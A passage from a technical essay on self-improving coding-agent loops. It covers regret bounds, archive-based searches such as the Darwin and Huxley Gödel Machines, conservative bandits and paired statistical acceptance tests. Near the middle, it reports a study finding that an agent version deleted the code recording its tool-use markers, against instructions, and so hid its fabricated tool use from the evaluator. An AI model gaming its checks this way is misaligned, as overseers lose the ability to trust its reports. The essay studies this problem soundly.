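Agent loops usually invent new versions as they run, so the set of available versions grows. Suppose a loop uses a version that scores 0.60 for 500 rounds, then invents one that scores 0.90 and uses it for another 500. Its regret is zero compared with the best version available in each round, but 500 × 0.30 = 150 compared with using the 0.90 version from the start. The first measure ignores slow invention, so a loop that never invents anything would also have zero regret. The second penalizes the loop for not using a version that didn't exist yet. A comparator that has to invent its own versions with the same resources avoids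 both problems.

The best version can also change, for instance when a developer replaces the underlying model. Suppose file A scores 0.80 for 500 rounds and 0.40 for the next 500, while file B does the reverse. Using either file throughout gives a total of 600 points, so a loop that always uses A has zero regret against the best single file, even though switching from A to B halfway would have given 800. Li and colleagues' version of EXP3 can follow such a switch because in every round it moves a small share of the weight to other files, including new ones.

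The bound is weaker when the comparator can switch files. With ten files and 1,000 rounds, the best choice of η gives a bound of about 215 against the best single file. If the algorithm redistributes a thousandth of the weight each round, the bound against the best pair of files with one switch is about 498, almost half a point per round. Over 100,000 rounds, with one part in 100,000 of the weight redistributed each round, that bound falls to about 0.058 points per round. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution* instead accounts for change by subtracting the accumulated shift in the task distribution from its guaranteed gain.

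The hardest case is when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a coding agent can use either a quick instruction file, which skips cleanup, or a careful one. In a tidy repository, the quick file scores 0.80 per round and the careful one 0.75. Using the quick file once leaves the repository permanently messy, and the scores fall to 0.50 and 0.45. An agent that always uses the quick file earns 0.80 + 999 × 0.50 = 500.3 points in 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is zero, because in every round the careful file would have scored lower on the repository as it stood. But always using the careful file would have earned 750 points.

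Policy regret does detect this, because it gives the comparator its own history, including the consequences of its earlier actions. Li and colleagues take the measure from 2012 work by Arora, Dekel and Tewari. In the example, policy regret is 249.7.

### Why regret is hard to measure

Calculating regret from its definition requires J*, which is usually unknown while the loop is still searching for the best version. Even with a short, fixed list of files, someone would have to estimate the true score of every file. If choices have lasting effects, they would also have to rerun the whole history under each alternative. Statistical tests of whether regret is shrinking have the same problem.

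Limits on regret are easier to find. Scores can't exceed 1, so a loop that averages 0.70 has an average regret of at most 0.30 against any fixed version on the same tasks. If a developer writes a version by hand that scores 0.85, average regret against the best available version is at least 0.15. Where regret falls between these limits depends on versions nobody has found.

Another approach is to use a comparator whose score is known by definition. In *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each task into a checklist before the agent starts, then grades the agent's work against it. The comparator is an imaginary agent that passes every check. If the real agent passed a check in nine out of ten runs before an edit and six out of ten after it, the gap to the comparator after the edit is 0.4 and the damage from the edit is 0.3. The loop adds the two, so a check that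 the edit made worse gets priority over one that already had an equally large gap.

Those numbers are useful for deciding what to repair next, but they are not regret in true score. The ideal agent may be impossible to build, and an agent can pass every item on a checklist that leaves out something important. *GUARD* guarantees that self-review scores don't fall on the batch of tasks the loop uses to accept or reject an edit, which is also narrower than a regret bound.

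### A regret bound for reflective agents

Li and colleagues prove a bound without measuring J*. They study reflective agents, whose model weights stay fixed while the agent turns feedback into lessons that it can reuse. The agent stores these lessons as rule cards. Each card is a fixed version of some instructions, and determines how likely the agent is to take each action in a given situation. Every task produces a loss between 0 and 1. If L_A is the agent's total loss over T tasks and M is the class of comparators, the regret is

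R_T = E[L_A] − inf E[L_μ], taken over every procedure μ in M.

The infimum is the minimum, or the value that the losses approach if there is no minimum. Each comparator is a complete procedure for writing, testing and choosing cards. It runs on its own history, within a hard budget, and can't use a card merely because the agent under study wrote it. Defining comparators this way accounts for growing sets and lasting effects.

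The agent doesn't have to run EXP3. The proof bounds the regret of a reference process that does, then adds up the differences between that process and the real agent. The result is informative only if those differences are small, and most of the assumptions serve to keep them small.

For generation, Li and colleagues assume that every attempt has at least a probability ρ of producing a card that suits the comparator, passes validation, stays in memory and can be used. After a success, the agent falls short of the comparator's ideal by at most δ per task on average. If the agent makes k attempts, which delay τ tasks, and n tasks follow, the loss from missing cards is at most

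τ + n[δ + (1−ρ)ᵏ].

Suppose ρ = 0.2, δ = 0.02, n = 1,000, and each attempt delays one task. Ten attempts give a bound of 10 + 20 + 107 = 137, and twenty give 20 + 20 + 12 = 52. With forty, the bound rises to about 60, because the extra delay outweighs the smaller chance of failure.

The attempts don't have to be independent, but ρ has to hold after every possible series of failures. That is a strong assumption for a language model, because an agent whose context is full of failed ideas may become less likely to find a good one. Li and colleagues give no estimate of ρ for a real agent.

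The scores that guide selection have to be right on average for each card, after any correction for missing results. Keeping a random sample of complete test reports satisfies this condition, but keeping only the reports of successful tests doesn't.

The full bound is

R_T ≤ U + A_T + T(δ_T + f_T) + κ(B_A + B_C).

U covers the loss from choosing among cards and the remaining differences from the reference process. A_T is the total delay, δ_T is the largest shortfall after a success, and f_T is the largest probability that all attempts fail. The last term bounds the effect of running the real agent and comparator instead of their idealised versions. It grows with B_A and B_C, the resources they use on the steps where the two differ.

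The bound gives an average regret that tends to zero only if U, A_T and B_A + B_C grow more slowly than T, and δ_T and f_T tend to zero. The condition on δ_T is demanding because even a constant shortfall of 0.02 per task adds a term linear in T, so the agent's cards have to get arbitrarily close to the comparator's ideal. Better cards are probably rarer, so ρ may fall as δ_T does. Li and colleagues allow for this, but the agent then needs more attempts, and failed attempts also use up the budget.

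A very simple agent shows that all the assumptions can hold together. In each task, the agent receives a 0 or a 1 and must return the same number. It starts with two wrong programs. After each of the first k tasks, it generates a candidate that has a 50% chance of being correct, and a perfect validator checks it. The agent then handles k² more tasks with the correct program, if it has found one. A small deployment fault can spoil one answer. With k = 10, the expected loss is about 10.3 over 110 tasks, compared with 110 for an agent that never reflects. The comparator gets a better prompt and repairs the program before the first task. It loses nothing, so the agent's regret is also about 10.3. The general bound gives 27.3.

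A second construction has an imperfect validator. A correct program again returns its input, while a wrong one always returns 0. The validator tests each program on m random inputs, each 0 or 1, so a wrong program passes only if every input is 0, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The agent uses whichever program passed most recently, so one false acceptance can replace a correct program and cause failures on every later task of that type.

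Suppose there are ten types of task. For each type, the agent makes ten attempts during ten preparation tasks, which it fails, and then handles 1,000 more. One of Li and colleagues' comparators uses the same generator and validator but makes its attempts before the tasks begin. Their formulas give these expected results over 10,100 tasks:

| Inputs tried per candidate | Chance that a wrong program passes | Agent's failures | Comparator's failures | Regret against this comparator |
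|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1,213 | 1,125 | 89 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 119 | 20 | 100 |

The agent with the weaker validator fails ten times as many tasks, yet has lower regret, because its comparator has the same false acceptances and they almost cancel out when regret is calculated. Anyone who looked only at regret, in the last column, would choose the wrong validator.

Li and colleagues checked all thirteen of their numbered results in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a formal proof. This helps with a result that has so many parts, because two lemmas might both be correct but describe slightly different processes. The proofs use only three standard axioms. However, the authors compared the English statements with the formal ones by hand, and they list broader claims from an earlier version that the proofs don't cover.

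Lean checks that the bounds follow from the assumptions, not that any language-model agent satisfies them, and Li and colleagues report no experiments on one. For a real coding agent, a developer would have to describe every part of the state that affects future scores, know the probability with which each card and each test result enters the record, and show how far one changed step can affect later tasks. Li and colleagues add that a finite set of observations can't by itself prove such conditions for every possible history.

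### Regret and runtime checks as parts of correctness

Computer scientists usually call a program correct if it gives the right output for each input. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents need a broader standard, which he calls behavioural correctness. An agent may run indefinitely and choose its course of action only after it receives a goal. It can also fail despite making sensible decisions with the information and resources it had.

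Foster proposes regret as one of several criteria. He defines it as V* − V^π, where V^π is the value the agent's policy achieves and V* is the value of an optimal policy with full information. He puts it alongside a safety envelope, a set of states the agent must never leave, because an agent can stay safe and still perform badly. Low regret doesn't guarantee safety either. In the loop that drops 31 times, each drop adds 0.40 to regret, even if one of them wipes a production database.

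Proving that an agent will never leave its safety envelope requires considering every policy it might generate, which Foster thinks may be intractable. He recommends enforcing the most important rules outside the agent, in a small, trusted mechanism such as a sandbox or a budget limit. Runtime verification similarly uses a monitor that checks the agent as it runs and intervenes when it is about to break a rule, so nobody has to analyse every possible policy in advance.

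Regret depends on what another policy would have achieved, so a monitor can't check it just by inspecting a command, the way it can when stopping an agent from deleting a database without a backup. Foster's satisficing criterion, which requires results above a fixed threshold, is easier to check. A team doesn't need to know the best possible rate to measure whether its coding agent resolved 70% of last month's bug reports.

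Foster's definition of regret also fits awkwardly with his view that an agent's decisions should be judged by what it knew and the resources it had. A comparator with full information penalizes an agent for not knowing things it had no way to learn. Li and colleagues' comparators, which have to find their own cards within a budget, are closer to that view. Foster offers no regret bound and calls establishing one for agents in open environments an unsolved problem.

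## Searching through worse revisions while deploying the best one

A loop that never accepts a worse version can have high regret, because reaching a better version sometimes requires going through a worse one. Some systems therefore let the search accept worse versions too. This is safe for users only if they don't have to use the search's current version.

### Two edits that help only together

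The earlier example of a local optimum had two edits, a test-first rule and a script that runs tests in isolation. They give four possible versions of the coding agent's instruction file:

| Version | True score J |
|---|---|
| Neither edit | 0.60 |
| Test-first rule only | 0.56 |
| Script only | 0.59 |
| Both edits | 0.72 |

If a loop measures J perfectly but tries only one edit at a time, it rejects both edits and stays at 0.60. Over 1,000 rounds, its total score is 120 points lower than if it had used both edits throughout.

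A noisy evaluator can get the loop unstuck by accident. If it tests each version on a separate draw of 40 tasks, the script-only version scores higher than the original about 42% of the time. When that happens, greedy acceptance keeps the script, and adding the test-first rule then raises J to 0.72. A stricter acceptance test would block many harmful edits, but it would also block this way out.

Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes the result as a fitness valley, which evolving populations often can't cross. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) builds on a 2011 theorem that any landscape with several peaks contains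 at least one such pair. A landscape with such a pair can still have only one peak, since a third mutation may open a way around the valley.

It isn't clear how common such pairs are among real edits to agents, and some theory assumes they don't exist. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a list of features that are each right or wrong. The agent solves a task only if every feature the task needs is right. Correcting a feature therefore never makes a solved task fail, so an agent in this model never has to get worse before it can improve.

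A loop could propose both edits at once, but 100 possible edits make 4,950 pairs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests having agents inspect varied modifications and merge the compatible ones, without using task scores to decide what to keep. More often, loops keep worse versions and build on them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark tests. Their system starts from one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each iteration works like this:

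1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a second language model read the parent's test logs and propose a general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on benchmark tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The chance of choosing a parent with score s and c working children is proportional to

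1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c).

The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second gives more weight to agents that the search has explored less. An agent that scores 0.20 and has no children gets a weight of 0.047, almost the same as one that scores 0.50 and has nine children.

In the two-edit example, suppose the archive holds the original file and its two children, one for each edit. The weights are 0.244 for the original, 0.711 for the script-only version and 0.646 for the test-first version, so there is an 85% chance that the next parent is one of the two worse versions. The proposer still has to come up with the missing edit, but the acceptance rule no longer prevents it from building on a worse version.

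Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. They also tried variants with different rules for choosing parents:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Archive, but the parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
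| No archive, and the parent is always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The variant without an archive made almost no progress. Unlike greedy acceptance, it builds on its latest child even when that child is worse. The full system can also build on worse versions, but it can return to earlier ones, and this variant can't. Its failure is evidence for keeping good versions rather than for building on bad ones. The variant also cost less, about $10,000 per SWE-bench run compared with $22,000 for the full system. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that the released logs for this variant cover only 20 attempts, so outsiders can check only part of the Polyglot result.

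The variant that always branches from the highest scorer is a better test of whether worse versions are useful parents. It finished behind the full system by about 10 points on SWE-bench and by four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result wasn't a fluke. The variant would need similar repeat runs before the gap could count as firm evidence.

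The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also includes two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored below its parent but had a descendant that set a new best score. Each dip could be a step that the later gains depended on, noise in the scores, or a harmful edit that later edits outweighed without needing it.

### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine still prefers parents with high scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a version's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Their system pools the results of a version and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

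estimated value = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose version A passes 24 of 40 tasks and its two children pass 20 and 22. Version B passes 22, and its children pass 27 and 29. A's clade has a pass rate of 66/120 = 0.55 and B's has 78/120 = 0.65. The system will therefore usually build on B, even though A itself scores higher.

To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each version from a distribution centred near its clade's pass rate, then picks the version with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there are few results, which gives little-tested versions a chance of being picked. The system decides separately whether to create a new agent or run another test on an existing one. After N tests, it creates an agent only if the archive holds no more than N^0.6 agents, which is about 55 after 800 tests.

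Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with the best measured score that any of a version's descendants reached. Each estimate counted in proportion to the number of tests behind it. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none:

| Estimate | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
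| Own score, SICA (an earlier self-improving agent) | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.626 |

To avoid circularity, the clade estimate excludes the branch with the best descendant. A correlation of 0.285 means a version's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variance in its best descendant's score.

Measurement noise probably explains some of that weakness. A score from ten tasks would predict poorly even if the true score predicted perfectly, and the clade estimate has an advantage because it pools more tests. Without the weighting, its lead over SICA's scores shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444 on SWE-bench, although it grows on Polyglot. The data therefore support the claim that measured scores are weak predictors more strongly than the claim that being a good agent differs from being a good ancestor.

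After 800 task evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The difference in computation was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of the saving came from running tests and edits in parallel. A longer run raised the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that weren't among those 500, the same agent scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% for its first ancestor.

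*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compared several search rules by the held-out score of the version each returned. On one programming benchmark, a rule modelled on the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored about the same as the others. But that rule used each version's own results instead of its descendants' results, so it didn't test the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main idea.

The clade estimate also can't identify a promising version before it has descendants. In the two-edit example, the script-only version has an expected pass rate of 0.59 until some child combines both edits. The estimate then directs more effort to that branch, but finding the first such child still depends on exploration.

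### Keeping the search away from users

Neither system did real work for anyone while it searched. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes rather than real development environments. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so a team that put every new version straight into use would have had a broken coding agent about half the time.

A team that needs its agent every day can keep the same separation permanently. The search maintains an archive of versions and tests them on copies of the team's repositories, while users stay on one deployed version. From time to time, the search selects a candidate, and the team compares it with the deployed version on tasks that the search hasn't used. The team switches only if the candidate performs better.

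In the two-edit example, the scores in the search might be 0.60, 0.59 and 0.72, while the deployed version's scores are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72. If every comparison is correct, the deployed version improves monotonically even though the search doesn't.

Choosing which version to deploy needs a different rule from choosing which to revise next, because a version worth exploring isn't necessarily worth using. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses its final agent using each agent's own results, ignoring those of its descendants. It ranks agents by a chosen percentile of the plausible range for their true scores. At the 1st percentile, an agent that passed 45 of 60 tasks ranks above one that passed 9 of 10, because ten tasks leave more room for a low true score.

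Fresh tasks matter because the best of many versions tends to have an inflated score on the tasks used to choose it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for it.

Separating the search from deployment takes money and time. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and the bugs in those tasks had already been fixed. Users also wait for improvements that the search has found but the team hasn't yet confirmed. Separation doesn't limit regret either, because the search may never find a better revision to nominate.

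### Conservative bandits

Some trials have to happen on real work. For instance, you can't learn from a copy of a repository whether its maintainers will accept the agent's changes. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule limits the total loss from trying new versions.

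Let μ₀ be the expected score of the default option, and μ₍ₛ₎ the expected score of the option used in round s. The learner must satisfy

μ₍₁₎ + μ₍₂₎ + … + μ₍ₜ₎ ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every round t,

where α is the fraction it may lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the learner's budget.

Suppose the coding agent's current file has a score of 0.60 and α is 0.1. The agent's average score per task must stay at or above 0.54, so each task with the current file adds 0.06 to the budget. An untested file might score 0, which would use up 0.54. The agent must therefore do nine tasks with the current file before it can risk one with a new file. If α is 0.01, it must do 99.

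Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option with the highest plausible score. It then calculates what the budget would be if every uncertain option were as bad as is plausible given the results so far. If that figure is at least zero, it uses its pick; otherwise, it uses the default. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round.

With K alternatives and n rounds, cumulative regret is at most of the order

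√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The second term is the price of caution. It doubles when α halves, but its share of each round's loss shrinks towards zero over a long run. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm satisfying the constraint must sometimes pay a price of order K/(αμ₀), so clever design can't remove it. Building up the whole budget first and exploring afterwards is much worse, because it multiplies the main term by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀).

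In a simulation, the default had a score of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three others had 0.4. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without the constraint.

Conservative bandits protect the running total but not each individual task. After 1,000 tasks with the current file, the coding agent's budget is 60, which allows 111 complete failures in a row. A team for which even one failure matters needs another safeguard. The theory also assumes a fixed list of options, but an agent loop keeps adding new files, each of which needs its own trials.

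### When a trial leaves something behind

Separating search from deployment protects users only if trial versions have no lasting effects. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the test environment resets between trials, that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on earlier events, and that only the final agent's performance counts. A trial that emails a customer or changes a live database breaks these assumptions, even if the team never deploys that version.

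Lasting effects also undermine conservative bandits. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions change the state of the world, going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. In the earlier example, suppose one use of the quick instruction file leaves the repository permanently messy. The careful file, which is the baseline, would have earned 0.75 per round in a tidy repository, so with α at 0.1 the agent must average at least 0.675. In the messy repository the careful file earns only 0.45, so going back to it reduces the budget by 0.225 every round.

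Even with perfectly isolated trials, a flawed evaluator can lead to deploying the wrong version. Zhang and colleagues also used their system to stop a model from pretending to use tools by writing out invented commands and results. The agent's software recorded markers whenever it really used a tool, and the evaluator counted a fabrication if those markers appeared in the model's own text. One version got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them. It still fabricated tool use, but the evaluator could no longer detect it. An honest version in the same archive scored 1.67.

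A separate comparison on new tasks would have chosen the cheating version again, because the evaluator would have missed its fabrications there too. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and report that such cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible.

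## Testing one revision against its predecessor

A team that keeps the search away from its users still has to decide whether the chosen candidate is really better than the deployed version. In a loop without a separate search, the team has to make this decision every round. The evidence is often results from only a few dozen tasks.

### How often greedy acceptance is wrong

Suppose the coding agent works through the same 40 tasks with each version of its instruction file. On 30 tasks the versions get the same result, and on the other 10 one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, each of these 10 disagreements is a coin flip. The candidate comes out ahead if it wins at least six, which has probability

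(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 386 / 1,024 ≈ 0.38.

With 10 disagreements, a 5–5 tie has probability 0.25, and greedy acceptance rejects ties. The other 0.75 splits evenly between the two versions, so the probability of keeping an edit that does nothing is (1 − probability of a tie)/2. This error rate is 0.31 with 4 disagreements, 0.41 with 20 and 0.46 with 100. Adding tasks therefore makes greedy acceptance slightly worse at rejecting such edits. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measured this by proposing edits with no effect to a loop that used batches of 40 tasks, and greedy acceptance kept 36% of them.

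Testing on more tasks does help reject harmful edits. If a candidate and the incumbent disagree on a quarter of all tasks, and the candidate wins only 40% of those disagreements, its true score is 5 points below the incumbent's. Greedy acceptance keeps this candidate 17% of the time with 10 disagreements and about 2% of the time with 100.

If a loop re-runs the incumbent for every comparison and tests thirty candidates that are no better, with 10 disagreements each time, it will accept about 30 × 0.38 = 11 of them. Some loops store the incumbent's old score instead, so a candidate has to beat the highest score so far. The same thirty candidates would then produce at most about three false acceptances on average. But the stored score is usually inflated by luck, so the loop will also reject candidates that are really better.

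### Comparing both versions on the same tasks

Suppose the agent solves half of all tasks with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.25, for a true score of 0.60. If each version gets its own draw of 40 tasks, one may score higher because it got more easy tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.24/40 + 0.24/40) = 0.110. If both versions get the same 40 tasks, an easy draw raises both scores and cancels out of the difference, and the standard error falls to 0.077.

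Miller gives the general formula:

variance (paired) = variance (unpaired) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n.

Here x_A and x_B are the two versions' success probabilities on a task, and their covariance is large when both are likely to succeed on the same tasks. This is usually true of two versions of one agent, since most edits change little. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is about p(1−p)/n, the same as for a single score. For the coding agent, that also gives a standard error of 0.077.

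Running each task several times helps a paired comparison more than it helps a single score. Pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of tasks, so most of what remains comes from the agent's randomness, which averages out over repeated runs. Wang calculated the smallest difference between two typical models that would be significant at the 5% level on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. It was 11 points with unpaired scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over many runs.

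Running both versions on the same tasks doesn't by itself fix greedy acceptance, because the error rate of 0.38 already assumes this pairing. The rule must also specify how large a lead is enough to accept the revision.

### Why only the disagreements count

Suppose the 40 tasks turn out like this:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 21 | 3 |
| Incumbent fails | 7 | 9 |

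The incumbent passes 24 of 40 tasks and the candidate 28, a rise of 10 percentage points. The two versions get the same result on 30 tasks, so those tasks can't show which is better. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the other 10, of which the candidate wins seven. If each were a coin flip, the probability of seven or more wins would be 176/1,024 = 0.17. This p-value is above the usual 5% level, so an acceptance test at that level would reject the candidate.

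The same net gain can be more or less convincing depending on the number of wins and losses behind it. Four wins and no losses also add 4 tasks, but the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. *SAGE*, which uses this test in its acceptance rule, contrasts a record of 5–3 (p = 0.36) with one of 8–0 (p = 0.004). The Martian-year edit's 4–2 record would have had a p-value of 0.34.

The number of tasks on which the two revisions agree does affect the size of the improvement. If the candidate wins seven of the tasks on which they differ and loses three, its score rises by 10 percentage points on a set of 40 tasks but only 1 point on a set of 400, although the evidence that it is better is equally strong.

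With so few disagreements, the exact test is stricter than its nominal 5% limit. Eight wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.055, so the candidate needs nine, and the chance of accepting one that is no better than its predecessor is 1.1%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. An 8–2 record then has a mid-p value of 0.033 and passes, but the error rate with exactly 10 disagreements rises to 5.5%, slightly over the limit.

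### Why repeated checking breaks the error rate

Checking the p-value as results come in and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 saves money on agent runs, but it raises the chance of a false positive above 5%. The 5% applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. A revision that wins the first five disagreements would pass (p = 0.031), even if it would have lost the next fifteen.

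If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, a single exact test after 20 disagreements will still accept it 2.1% of the time. Testing after every disagreement raises that rate to 9.9%. The error rate keeps growing with the number of tests, and *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it can reach 100% if the tester can collect unlimited data.

The mistake is common among people too. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether their results were significant. They argue that statisticians should stop disapproving of this and provide tests that allow it.

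### Testing by betting

An e-process is such a test, and the easiest way to understand it is as a betting game. ZayxShawn's method, PACE, uses the game to compare two versions of an agent:

1. Start with a wealth E of 1.
2. Run both versions on the next task. If they get the same result, go on to another task.
3. If they disagree, multiply E by 1 + λ if the candidate won and by 1 − λ if it lost. λ is the fraction of the wealth that the tester bets on the candidate.
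4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the tester is willing to allow. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

Let q be the probability that the candidate wins the next disagreement, given everything that has happened so far. The expected wealth after the bet is

q × E(1 + λ) + (1 − q) × E(1 − λ) = E × [1 + λ(2q − 1)].

If the candidate is no better, q is at most 1/2, and the expected wealth after the next bet is no more than the current wealth. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. No rule for when to stop can raise the expected wealth above its starting value, so the expected wealth at any stopping time is at most 1.

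Ville's inequality follows from this. Imagine that the tester stops betting the first time the wealth reaches 20. Wealth is never negative, so if the probability of reaching 20 were more than 1/20, the expected final wealth would be more than 1. In general,

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The bound covers all the times the tester might look, so checking after each task doesn't raise the error rate.

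ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so the threshold is 1/α = 20. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷ = 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6. A loss halves the wealth, so a candidate that loses once needs ten wins, because nine leave it at 19.2.

| Losses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed to reach 20 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 16 |

The 7–3 record in the earlier table gives a wealth of only 2.14. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that 1 divided by the wealth can serve as a p-value, which here is 0.47. The exact test gave a lower value for the same record, 0.17, because it doesn't allow checking at any time.

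Part of this penalty is avoidable. With unlimited tasks, a coin-flip candidate has between a 3.3% and 5% chance of reaching 20, because a winning bet can't take the wealth from below 20 to more than 30. Within 10 disagreements, the chance is only 0.4%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum sample size can use a lower threshold, but may lose the error guarantee if they continue past that size. For a maximum of 10 disagreements, a threshold of 8 is enough. Six straight wins reach it, as does a 7–1 record, and a coin-flip candidate passes 3.9% of the time.

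The guarantee requires q to be at most 1/2 at every disagreement, given all the earlier results. Task order can break this condition. Suppose a candidate is better on one repository and worse by the same amount on another, and the loop finishes all the bugs from the first repository before starting on the second. The candidate is no better overall, but it may win eight in a row before the loop reaches the tasks it does worse on. Shuffling the tasks helps, but if there are only a few repositories, it is safer to update the wealth once per repository. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* similarly counts survey respondents rather than individual answers.

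An update for a whole repository can multiply E by 1 + λD, where D is the average difference in score, which lies between −1 and 1. The same rule works for graded scores, such as the share of test cases a program passes. McNemar's test requires reducing these scores to wins and losses first.

### When a fixed bet loses evidence

A bet of 0.5 is too large for a small improvement. Over many disagreements, the typical wealth grows only if the average logarithm of the multiplier is positive:

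q ln 1.5 + (1 − q) ln 0.5 > 0, which requires q > ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is better than the incumbent, yet its typical wealth shrinks by about 3.3% per disagreement. After 100 disagreements, it is around 0.03 of its starting value. Expected wealth still grows, but only because a few very lucky runs raise the average. The candidate may pass if it gets lucky early, but running more tasks won't help it pass.

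Wealth grows fastest with the Kelly bet, λ = 2q − 1. When q = 0.6, the Kelly bet is 0.2, and wealth takes about 150 disagreements to reach 20. If the versions disagree on a quarter of tasks, confirming this gain of 5 points takes about 600 tasks. When q = 0.8, the Kelly bet is 0.6, and wealth reaches 20 after about 16 disagreements. The fixed bet of 0.5 does almost as well when q = 0.8, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone looking for large improvements.

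The tester doesn't know q in advance but can change the bet, λ, as results come in. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, require only that each bet depend on past results. The expected-wealth formula holds for any λ between 0 and 1, so Ville's inequality still applies when the tester changes λ before each disagreement.

The tester can estimate q from the record so far as (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), where w is the number of wins and l the number of losses. The tester then makes the corresponding Kelly bet, or no bet if the estimate is below 1/2. The bet is 0 at first, 1/3 after one win and 1/2 after two. Eight straight wins still suffice, bringing the wealth to 28.4. Without the added 1 and 2 in the formula, a single win would produce an estimate of 100% and a bet of the entire wealth. One loss would then reduce the wealth to zero, and no later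 wins could restore it.

The tester can also divide the starting wealth among several fixed bets and add up the results, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. With a fifth of the money on λ = 0.2, a candidate with q = 0.6 needs roughly 230 disagreements, compared with 150 if all the money were on that bet. The test takes longer, but the wealth still grows, whereas a fixed bet of 0.5 would have lost it.

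For one adaptive strategy, *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) gives a lower limit of exp(nv²/8 − ln n) on the wealth after n bets, where v is the average outcome when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The first term eventually outgrows the second for any steady advantage, so the tester will always detect it, though this may take a long time. For q = 0.6, v is 0.2, and the limit doesn't reach 20 until about 2,100 disagreements.

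### The real improvements a test misses

A test's power is the probability that it accepts a candidate that is better. The table shows the probability of acceptance when the two versions get different results on 10 of 40 tasks.

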